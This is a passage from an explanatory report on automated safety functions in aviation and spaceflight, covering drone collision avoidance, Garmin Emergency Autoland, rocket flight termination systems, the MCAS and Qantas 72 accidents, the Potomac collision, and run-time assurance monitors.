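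Another reason is that current systems calculate how to avoid traffic, but not how to return to the route without causing a new conflict. In the 2019 NASA simulation, one pilot lost safe separation by turning back too soon.

Stroeve and colleagues simulated what can happen when two drones with ACAS Xu keep avoiding each other and turning back. They ran 72 encounters between drones flying at 120 to 140 knots, with computer models as the remote pilots. The modeled pilots mostly followed the guidance that the system gives well before a resolution advisory (RA) becomes necessary, which shows which headings and vertical speeds to avoid. Unlike RAs, this guidance is not coordinated between the two aircraft.

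In one encounter, two drones converged at an angle, one climbing and the other descending. When they manoeuvred 14.5 seconds after receiving guidance, a delay that included time to talk to a controller, they weaved up and down and from side to side before getting past each other. With a delay of only 4.5 seconds, they weaved faster and never got past each other. Five minutes after they should have crossed, they were still about 1,500 feet apart vertically and changing course every few seconds. Together they had flown an extra 53,400 feet, about ten miles. Stroeve and colleagues call this kind of endless mutual adjustment livelock, a term from computer science.

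Random sensor errors broke the deadlock in seven of ten repeated runs by making the drones behave less symmetrically. When the pilots followed the guidance both vertically and horizontally, the shorter delay reduced losses of the required separation from 9.7% of encounters to 2.8%. But alerts were still active two minutes after the planned crossing in 14.6% of runs, up from 10.4%.

Pilots who followed only the resolution advisories (RAs) came closest to what an automatic mode would do. They lost the required separation in at least 75% of encounters without sensor errors, compared with at most 28% for pilots who followed the early guidance. This is unsurprising, because an RA comes only when a collision threatens. None of these RA-only encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. When the pilots flew only the vertical part of the RAs, no encounter was prolonged. When they flew only the horizontal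 part, about one in six encounters was prolonged, and at least one of the 720 runs with sensor errors ended in a near mid-air collision. These results suggest that climbs and descents are the safest part to automate, although 72 simple encounters are limited evidence for a general rule.

The simulated pilots followed the guidance mechanically. A real pilot or controller would presumably notice the weaving and stop it, and right-of-way rules would often require only one drone to give way. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for handling the early guidance, and that automating it in its current form could cause livelock.

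Engineers have yet to work out how to return an aircraft to its course automatically. In 2018, Scheff searched more than 100 regulations, standards and papers and found no guidance for designers on how to calculate the return manoeuvre. Few of the companies he dealt with were working on it. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still listed the return to course as a subject of ongoing research.

### Advisories during a lost link

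When the link is down, the remote pilot cannot fly the advisory or ask for permission to return. If the automatic mode is also off or missing, the drone loses its last protection against a collision and depends on the other aircraft to get out of the way.

Bleakley and Sunil tested this case near Rotterdam, using TCAS rather than ACAS Xu. The simulated drone lost its link just after take-off and headed for a holding point at 3,000 feet, as its lost-link procedure required. A departing Boeing 737 came into conflict with it. The experimenters had told the 737's pilot to ignore the advisory, so only the drone responded. It descended automatically, avoided the airliner, climbed back to 3,000 feet and continued to the holding point.

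Afterwards the participants discussed whether the drone should return to its previous altitude by itself or stay where the manoeuvre had left it. Returning could recreate the conflict, but TCAS could respond again, and the controller could move the other aircraft. Staying might leave the drone below controlled airspace or between two standard altitudes, which the controller would then have to clear of other traffic. The controllers preferred the automatic return because it is predictable.

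This reverses the usual rule, but for a similar reason. When the link works, a drone that turned back without permission would surprise the controller. When the link is lost, the controller already knows the planned altitude and expects the drone to be there.

The evidence comes from a single scenario, with retired controllers and one remote pilot, in a study that the drone's manufacturer commissioned. The approach controller could see that the drone was avoiding the 737 on a radar display that showed when an aircraft was following an RA. Dutch controllers did not have such a display at the time. The remote pilot was on the phone to the controller throughout but did not know about the conflict, and would have liked a warning in case the link came back during the manoeuvre. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that controllers warn the remote pilot by phone when they have time.

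## Automatic emergency landing and flight termination

A drone that has lost its link can circle a holding point only until its fuel or battery runs low. Onboard automation must then choose where to end the flight. Garmin's Emergency Autoland makes this choice for small passenger aircraft when the pilot has collapsed. Many rockets carry a computer that destroys them if they stray off course.

### From the button to the runway

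The Air Current traces Garmin's Autoland to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and its two pilots stopped answering the radio. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, approved Autoland in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

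Besides its button, Autoland has automatic triggers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) lists two for a small Cirrus jet. The first is a minute in the autopilot mode that levels the aircraft, which suggests that nobody is flying. The second is descending through 15,000 feet in an emergency descent, which a loss of cabin pressure can set off. On some other aircraft types, a long period without pilot input can also lead Autoland to activate.

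The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) gives the fullest account of what follows:

1. The system warns the people on board and waits, so that a pilot can cancel. The wait is up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and typically two minutes after an automatic start, although the Cirrus waits only 10 seconds in both cases.
2. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, and an automated voice calls mayday on the frequency the pilot last used.
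3. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, while it picks an airport. Controllers can use the pause to move other aircraft out of the way.
4. It announces the airport, the runway and the minutes remaining, then flies to the point where the final approach begins. If it arrives too high, it circles down.
5. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport it switches to the airport's own frequency and repeats its message every 90 seconds.
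6. It lowers the flaps and wheels and follows satellite guidance down. Near the ground it uses a radar altimeter to time the flare, the slight raising of the nose before touchdown.
7. It brakes to a stop on the runway, usually shuts down the engines, and announces that a disabled aircraft is in the way.

Choosing the airport takes the most judgement. Autoland considers airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter, and needs one with a published satellite-navigation approach. According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, the software weights each factor a pilot would consider, including runway length, wind, rain, terrain, fuel and whether the airport has a control tower, and ranks the airports in 0.8 seconds or less. If the landing is more than 20 minutes away, it estimates where storms will have moved by then. It normally steers around rain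 above a set intensity. If the aircraft is already in such rain, the system relaxes the limit and flies on, but still steers around any more of it ahead.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* warns pilots that Autoland doesn't detect other traffic or follow controllers' instructions, and that it may land against the flow of other aircraft. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. It also won't abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. Older versions could choose a closed runway, though newer ones read digital closure notices.

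Autoland also does not respond to a TCAS resolution advisory. TCAS in the other aircraft may then have to reverse its advisory, for instance from a climb to a descent, because the aircraft under Autoland hasn't moved as expected. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), by the controllers' federation IFATCA, states the opposite, but the two regulators agree with each other and are more likely to be right.

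### An absent pilot, not a slow one

Autoland flies straight ahead for 25 seconds, about twice the time that the drone in the earlier climb example had to begin its manoeuvre, and the landing takes many minutes more. A healthy pilot has time to choose an airport and fly there, so the case for Autoland rests on q, the chance that the human cannot act at all, rather than on human slowness.

Emergency Autoland gives the pilot several chances to resume flying. After a loss of pressure, it first descends to thicker air, where a pilot who has passed out may wake up, and starts the landing only if nobody intervenes. Franklin notes in *Emergency Autoland* (2021), written for EASA, that a pilot who recovers can take back control at any time. The Airbus A350 automates less. According to IFATCA, its autopilot begins a rapid descent if the crew doesn't react within 15 seconds of a pressure alert, but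 it does not go on to choose an airport and land.

The absence of a pilot also changed how reliable Autoland had to be. Airliners that land themselves in fog have two or three of each critical component, and their target is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this standard would have put the system out of reach of most small aircraft. Garmin argued that a flight without a pilot is already close to lost, and the regulators let it meet a lower standard. Straub declined to say which requirements they relaxed.

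The argument is sound as long as the pilot really is absent. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashed once in 100 landings and that every aircraft without a pilot would otherwise crash. The system would then save 99 aircraft out of 100. But if a healthy crew in the same weather would crash only once in 10,000 landings, letting Autoland land instead would make a crash a hundred times more likely.

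Losing the only pilot doesn't always mean a crash. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in 2024 a passenger safely landed a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, after its pilot died of cardiac arrest. Such landings are rare enough to make the news, so the assumption that losing the only pilot means a crash is roughly right.

Autoland has also activated when the pilot was able to fly. On 14 September 2024, something struck the windscreen of a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, at 1,540 feet above the ground. The Autoland warning appeared, and 10 seconds later the system took over. The pilot regained control about 10 seconds after that, but within five seconds the warning appeared again, and the system took over for another 9 seconds. The pilot then landed normally. The preliminary report does not establish what triggered the system. The pilot could stop it with a button on the control stick,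 but a remote pilot would have needed a working link to stop it.

### Colorado, 20 December 2025

The first emergency that Autoland handled from start to finish also involved pilots who were able to fly the aircraft. A King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop had fitted Autoland to it in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure.

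Both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. They had time, since useful consciousness at 25,000 feet lasts three to five minutes, according to *Autoland in Practice* by the training company BGS. The emergency descent began automatically, and tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show that the aircraft levelled off at 18,000 feet over high terrain. Autoland then engaged by itself and chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

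The pilots let Autoland continue. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes a statement from their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, explaining why. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)", meaning that the pilots could not take back one task and leave it the rest. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it went wrong.

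Meanwhile, the automated voice reported "pilot incapacitation" on the tower's frequency and announced a landing in 19 minutes. Autoland let the pilots speak only on the emergency frequency, where a pilot flying nearby heard one of them, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The recording of the tower's frequency contains no human voice from the King Air. The controller treated the plane as having no working radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway. It landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

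The system correctly detected the loss of cabin pressure but mistook the pilots' choice not to intervene for an inability to do so. Auto-GCAS also relies on a pilot's inaction, but the reason for that inaction hardly matters there. It matters a great deal after a loss of pressure, because a conscious crew might still want help with the landing but would need a radio and would not need an ambulance.

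Because of the mistake, emergency vehicles turned out for two people who walked off the aircraft and needed no treatment, and controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) first reported an incapacitated pilot, based on the automated message, and was later corrected. A more serious danger came from the flight manual, which did not mention that Autoland will not abandon a landing. A crew waiting for it to avoid a vehicle on the runway could have waited too long.

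Much of this looks fixable. A button that lets the pilots confirm they are conscious could change the message and free the radio without switching off the automatic landing. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin was learning from the event.

The FAA announced that it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Neither appears to have published findings since. In October 2026 Daleo still listed Colorado as the only recorded real-world activation, a count that omits the brief ones near Austin. On the public record, Autoland has yet to rescue anyone whose pilot was truly unable to fly. That reflects how rarely pilots become incapacitated, and the Colorado landing is still good evidence that the system works in cloud, ice and mountains.

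### Rockets that end their own flight

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within seconds and cannot be flown to a runway. Large American rockets therefore carry explosive charges that tear open the fuel tanks. For decades, an officer at the launch range decided when to fire them. The officer used radar and radio data to track the rocket's impact point, where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crossed a line that safety staff had drawn on the map before the launch, the officer fired the charges by radio.

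An autonomous flight safety system does the same work on board the rocket. Duplicate computers take the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, repeatedly calculate its impact point, and check that point against rules loaded before launch. One rule may forbid the impact point from crossing a boundary, and another may require it to pass through a gate before the rocket can continue over land. A third limits how long the rocket may fly without valid position data. Engineers calculate that limit in advance from the shortest time in which a rocket last known to be on course could turn and endanger someone.

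Speed was one reason for the change. Late in a launch, the impact point can move several kilometres every second. If it moves at 4 kilometres a second, it travels 12 kilometres in the 3 seconds an officer might take to respond, but only 2 in the half second a computer might take. Safety staff have to allow for the slower response by drawing the line further from the coast, which means terminating more flights that would have done no harm.

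Ending a flight from the ground also depends on a radio link, which can fail. In May 2017, Rocket Lab's first small Electron rocket was climbing normally from New Zealand when the safety officers' equipment briefly lost its data. They could no longer tell where the rocket was, so they ended the flight, as their procedure required. Rocket Lab traced the fault to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. An onboard system doesn't depend on this link. It also needs fewer radars, transmitters and staff, and it can handle boosters that fly back to land separately.

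SpaceX made the first operational launch with such a system from the main Florida range on 19 February 2017, when a Falcon 9 carried cargo to the International Space Station. The system had flown on earlier launches without the power to act, so engineers could compare its decisions with the officers'. Rocket Lab followed in December 2019.

The best-known failure came on 20 April 2023, on the first full test flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost steering and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The onboard system detected the deviation and fired the charges, and SpaceX reported that all the detonators worked. But Elon Musk estimated that the rocket took about 40 more seconds to break up.

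The decision to destroy the rocket was correct, but the explosives were too weak to carry it out promptly. A human officer's radio command would have set off the same charges, so the delay is not a reason to return to officers on the ground. It does show that tests of a protective function need to cover its final action as well as its decision, since the safety case for a launch assumes that a rocket breaks up almost at once after the system decides to destroy it. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight. When the FAA closed its investigation in September 2023, its 63 corrective actions included more analysis and testing of the safety system.

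In January 2025, a fire broke out on the upper stage of a later Starship, and SpaceX lost contact before the rocket had violated any rule. About three minutes later it broke up, and SpaceX concluded that the onboard system had triggered by itself. The system is meant for cases like this, since no officer could have sent the command after contact was lost. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, airliners turned away or waited, and the FAA received one report of minor damage to a car. Destroying a rocket scatters smaller pieces over a wide area, and those pieces can still cause harm.

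### Delivery drones that land or open a parachute

On a small drone, a weak battery or a lost link usually leaves minutes, enough to fly to a planned site, but a failed motor may leave almost no time. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that stops flying at 100 metres hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds, at 160 kilometres an hour. The drone pilots who only had to click NASA's "Send" button took nearly 3 seconds. In that time the drone would fall 40 metres, and a parachute needs some of the remaining height to open.

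A parachute that slows the drone to 5 metres a second cuts the energy of the impact to about an eightieth, but the drone can no longer control where it lands. From 100 metres the descent takes 20 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres a second would carry the drone 160 metres sideways, perhaps from an empty field onto a road.

Two Matternet drones that Swiss Post used to carry medical samples had accidents in Zurich in 2019. In January, one came down in the lake under its parachute, harming nobody. In May, another released its parachute, but the connecting line broke and the drone crashed in woodland about 50 metres from a group of young children. As with Starship, the decision to act was right, but the hardware failed.

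Zipline's fixed-wing delivery aircraft carry a parachute for emergencies, while Wing's drones can descend and land under power. In September 2022, a Wing drone in Logan, Queensland, made a precautionary landing on overhead power lines, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity. The drone landed gently, but a person looking at the site would have avoided it.

### Whose risk, and who chose

Autoland protects the people on board but shifts some of the danger to others. If the aircraft can't detect traffic, other pilots must keep clear of it, and if it won't abandon a landing, controllers must empty the runway. Under the FAA's notice to controllers, *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), an automated voice message from the aircraft counts as a declaration of emergency. IFATCA describes simulations of a similar system for airliners in which the German air traffic service closed the runway when the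 aircraft was still 25 nautical miles away, and a Spanish research centre suggested 50. At 150 knots, that means stopping other landings for 10 or 20 minutes.

That trade is reasonable when false activations are rare and lives are at stake on board. A rocket's safety system makes the opposite trade, sacrificing the vehicle to protect uninvolved people. An uncrewed delivery drone is like the rocket in this respect. If it is in trouble and the way to a landing pad crosses a crowded street, it may do better to ditch in a pond, even if the drone is lost. A pilotless air taxi has passengers as well as people beneath it, so its designers can't simply copy either system.

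In each case, someone set these priorities long before the emergency. For Autoland, the aircraft's manufacturer decides how much each factor counts in choosing an airport. Piper, for example, set 5,000 feet as the preferred minimum runway length for its M600 but would accept 4,500 if there was no other choice. Garmin's test pilots checked the resulting choices until they agreed with them. The system also tends to avoid airports with more than 15 million passengers a year, which avoids closing a runway at a busy hub but may mean a longer flight for someone having a stroke.

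The FAA publishes its central limit on the risk that a rocket launch poses to the public. The expected number of public casualties per launch must not exceed one in 10,000, and anyone can argue that this is too high or too low. Autoland's weightings are harder for outsiders to dispute because they belong to the companies that set them, and the public that shares the risk had no obvious part in choosing them.

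Deciding in advance lets people weigh the options calmly and test them, which no one can do during a depressurisation over the Rockies. But they have to foresee the circumstances. Rocket engineers write rules for a single flight of several minutes along a known path, with ships and aircraft already cleared away. Autoland's designers had to write rules for thousands of aircraft, over years, near any airport, and they did not plan for a conscious crew that would want to keep the system on and use the radio.

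The case for a lower standard of reliability does not apply well to remotely piloted aircraft. Garmin could treat the loss of the pilot as a rare catastrophe, but every drone operator has to expect lost links, and the automation will have to land the aircraft when one occurs. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for cargo aircraft that it hopes to fly without a pilot on board, told The Air Current that it is designing to the full standards because it intends the system for everyday use.

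The remote case is easier in other ways. A drone can measure directly whether its link is working, whereas Autoland had to infer the crew's state. The drone could report "link lost" without making any claim about the pilot. A delivery drone also flies the same routes repeatedly, so its operator can choose emergency landing sites along each one and inspect them for power lines. While the link works, a supervisor can remove a site from the list, for instance because a football match has started there.

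## When the automation is wrong

In Colorado, Autoland landed the King Air safely but broadcast a wrong message about its crew. Other errors can crash the aircraft. A false activation occurs when a protective function acts on bad data and there is no danger. A nuisance activation occurs when the function works as designed but a competent pilot would see no need for it to act. A missed activation occurs when the function fails to act on a real danger. The function can also announce that it has taken over and then do nothing.

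### One sensor and an assumed three-second response

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled near a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If the wing met the air at too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

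The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots brought it back up, the software waited five seconds and pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 a wrong reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The two crashes killed 346 people.

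Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would begin to counter an unwanted MCAS activation within about three seconds. The NTSB said in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews' responses had not matched that assumption. The bad reading that activated MCAS had also set off other warnings. The Ethiopian pilots faced a barrage of alarms that shook, clacked and lit up the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019). Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not tested pilots with all the alerts going at once. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They took more than three minutes to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, but landed safely.

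MCAS adjusted the aircraft's handling in a rare part of flight and was not a last-resort function. Both aircraft would have been safer if it had done nothing. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Auto-GCAS, by contrast, shows the pilot when it is about to act and returns control within seconds, so the MAX accidents are weak evidence against functions like it.

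They are strong evidence against a safety case that relies on a human to stop a false activation quickly. A remote pilot who sees an unexplained dive and several alarms would need much longer to respond than NASA's drone pilots took to click "Send" on an advisory they were expecting.

Boeing's repair made MCAS compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree. MCAS now pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

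### Three sensors and a flaw in the voting

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three flight-data units began sending brief spikes of wrong data. Two minutes later the flight computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed within three minutes.

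The computers compared readings from the three units. They normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two. If one of those differed sharply from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then responded to a high angle of attack that did not exist. Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw.

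The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, and judged the rate acceptable for a failure of this severity. The usual limit for such a failure on an airliner is one per 10 million flight hours. However, one event in 28 million hours is also consistent with a true rate of about one per 6 million, so the flight record could not prove that the design met the limit.

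The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A remote pilot would have learned of the dive only when it was nearly over. An override therefore gives little protection against a short false activation. But the Qantas case is less relevant to functions that can wait for confirmation. Ground collision avoidance could require the danger to persist over several readings, because terrain does not appear and vanish within a fraction of a second.

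### A correct calculation and an unnecessary manoeuvre

Nuisance activations can happen without any fault. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 11,000 feet while another climbs at 3,000 feet per minute to level off at 10,000 feet. As the second aircraft passes 9,500 feet, TCAS projects its climb and calculates that it will reach 11,000 feet in 30 seconds. TCAS may then issue a resolution advisory (RA) to the level aircraft, although the climbing aircraft will level off in 10 seconds. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes such advisories as a known problem that improvements to TCAS have reduced but not eliminated.

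An airline crew loses little by following one, but a drone may leave its assigned altitude while its pilot is attending to another aircraft.

LeClair and colleagues count an early activation of automatic ground collision avoidance as a nuisance only if nobody has to step in to keep it from becoming dangerous. They aim for no more than one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours of cruise over mountains, and would allow one in 10 hours for continuous flight close to mountainous terrain. The software that researchers ran on recorded Cessna flights activated about twice an hour, which is about 20 times the looser limit.

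Air traffic controllers also get many needless alerts. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of their conflict alerts are nuisances. At Washington's Reagan National Airport, a conflict alert could be heard in the background of 18 of a controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before a collision.

### The Washington collision

In January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. A helicopter flying along the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

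TCAS, the last barrier on the jet, gave the crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). Airline crews learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and these pilots were busy landing. TCAS did not follow with a resolution advisory because it blocks all such advisories once a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message.

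The danger was real, but TCAS was designed not to order a manoeuvre in this situation, so this was a missed activation. The engineers had set the limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger RAs in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could eliminate many of these unnecessary RAs, but nobody revised the limit.

The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. The traffic alert came 8 seconds earlier, but there was still no RA, because ACAS Xa has the same limits. When the researchers allowed RAs down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. That result assumes the crew would have followed the advisory, and it doesn't account for the harm from unnecessary advisories. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within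 one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other 390 times a month on average. A lower limit would presumably trigger RAs in some of those encounters, and some of those RAs would interrupt landings needlessly. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them.

By September 2026, the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). A House bill called the ALERT Act would require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS (AVBrief, *ALERT Bill Would Mandate New Collision Avoidance System*). Without a change to the altitude limits as well, the new system would still have given the jet's crew no RA. Congress had not acted by late November, when the flight attendants' union was still lobbying for this bill and a related one (Association of Flight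 Attendants-CWA, 2026, *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly*).

### The dilemma of switching off

TCAS inhibits its resolution advisories where they are often wrong. Auto-GCAS inhibits itself when it cannot verify its sensor data. In both cases, staying passive keeps the function from causing harm, but it leaves a time-critical emergency to a human who is too slow to handle it.

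Whether a doubtful function should act depends on two separate things a human might do, which are to rescue the aircraft if the function stays passive and to stop the function if it acts wrongly. Acting is the better choice when

p × s × (1 − w) > (1 − p) × h × (1 − v)

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that the manoeuvre prevents the crash, and w the chance that the human would have prevented it anyway. On the other side, h is the chance that a needless manoeuvre causes a crash if nobody stops it, and v the chance that the human stops it in time. With invented values of 0.9 for s and 0.2 for h, the results are:

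| Human backup | w | v | Act if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can usually rescue the aircraft and stop the function | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Too slow to rescue the aircraft, but can stop the function | 0 | 0.95 | 1.1% |
| Can do neither | 0 | 0 | 18% |

The second row includes a long automatic landing that a supervisor watches over a working link. The function should act on slight evidence there, because the supervisor can correct it. The third row includes a drone that has lost its link and one whose manoeuvre takes only two seconds. In both cases, nobody will step in if the function fails to act or stop it if it starts a wrong manoeuvre, so it needs better evidence before it acts.

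No threshold setting removes the dilemma. Better data can narrow the range of cases in which the function is in doubt, as transponders that reported "on the ground" could have done for TCAS. The aircraft can also avoid situations that require a function that is off. If a drone's terrain data becomes doubtful, the drone could climb to a safe height while it still has minutes to spare, provided its software treats the inhibit itself as a slow contingency instead of waiting for a fast one.

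### Engaged on the display only

Public accident reports contain few clear cases of a protective function indicating that it has engaged when it has not. The closest case is the Washington helicopter, whose transponder could broadcast its position every second through a service called ADS-B Out. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew probably switched to the setting that should have started these broadcasts, but the helicopter sent none. FAA data also show none from it in the previous two years.

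The NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet could not receive the broadcasts. Army rules also kept the broadcasts off on many flights, so their absence would not have stood out. But the case shows that a setting on a panel is poor evidence that a system works. Starship's safety system failed at a later step. Its charges fired, but the rocket flew on for about 40 seconds.

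A failed engagement leaves a remote pilot worse off than having no automation, because the pilot starts responding late. In the earlier climb example, the drone had to begin climbing within 12 seconds. The NASA pilots who took 6.5 seconds to notice a failure during an automatic manoeuvre would need about 4.5 more to send a climb command by hand, and the link and display add up to 2.5. The total of 13.5 seconds is too long.

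A function that acts only once in thousands of hours can also be broken for a long time before anyone finds out. If it fails silently at a rate r per hour and someone tests it every T hours, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly

r × T / 2

If an emergency function fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average, testing it every 1,000 hours leaves a 5% chance that it won't work in an emergency. Testing it before every two-hour flight cuts that chance to 0.01%. During a manoeuvre, the display should show the climb rate that the sensors measure, not merely that the computer has commanded a climb.

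### Redundancy, simplicity and design assurance

A function with one sensor cannot distinguish a fault from a danger. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so it has to switch off, as MCAS now does. With three, it can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two and keep working. This voting fails if the rule has a flaw, as on the Qantas flight, or if the sensors share a cause of failure, such as ice. A second navigation receiver also doesn't help if the terrain map is wrong.

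Software needs a defence other than redundant copies, because copies of the same program share the same mistakes. The FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* argues that each safety system should handle only one kind of threat, because the work of checking a system grows exponentially with its complexity.

Functions that are kept separate can conflict. A collision avoidance system without terrain data could order a descent into a hill, so TCAS blocks descent advisories near the ground. Each such rule adds another inhibit, and engineers have to check how the functions and inhibits work together as well as individually.

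Regulators require more rigorous checking of software whose failure could do more harm. Design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The level describes how rigorously the software was developed and checked, but does not give its failure rate.

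LeClair and colleagues propose level C for automatic ground collision avoidance in the smallest single-engine aircraft. They would keep the system independent of the autopilot, which would carry out the system's commands only within normal limits. A wrong command could then start a needless turn or climb, but could not move the controls to their stops.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

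Some controllers, such as those that use machine learning, can be too complex to check thoroughly. Run-time assurance leaves such a controller in charge of ordinary flying but adds a simpler monitor that engineers can verify. When the controller is about to break a safety limit, the monitor replaces or changes the controller's commands. Auto-GCAS supervises a human pilot in the same way.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It then repeats three steps:

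1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began now.
2. It finds the smallest margin to the limit anywhere on that path, and checks that the path ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

In the simplest form, the mixture is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

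where λ is 0 when the margin is large and 1 when it has gone. If the pilot asks for 0 g, the backup manoeuvre calls for 3 g and λ is 0.5, the aircraft pulls 1.5 g. The method belongs to a family called control barrier functions, which mathematically define a region that the aircraft can always remain inside. The proof holds only if the model of the aircraft is accurate and the backup manoeuvre works.

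In 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g, altitude and horizontal position. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Fourteen successes show that the method works on a real fighter, but they are too few to provide much evidence about rare failures. A human pilot gave the commands, so the flights did not test the monitor against an AI controller in the air. The monitor also still needs good sensors. If the altitude reading is 500 feet too high, Guardrails will keep the aircraft above a floor that is 500 feet too low.

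Gradual blending may suit a cockpit pilot, who can feel the aircraft resisting. A remote pilot would see only that the aircraft was partly following the command, and might command a steeper descent to compensate. The display would have to show how much of the command the monitor is letting through.

### How many crashes a safety function may cause

LeClair and colleagues judge automatic ground collision avoidance by a risk ratio, which they borrow from collision avoidance between aircraft:

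risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

Collisions that happen with the system installed include those it was never meant to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose 100 collisions would happen without the system, and with it there are 10 of the first kind, 5 of the second and 2 of the third. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is then 17/100, or 0.17. A ratio below 1 means that the system prevents more collisions than it causes.

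One proposed standard would allow one false activation that creates a risk of collision in every 100,000 flight hours in cruise, and one in every 10,000 near airports. The figures come from FAA guidance on false TCAS advisories.

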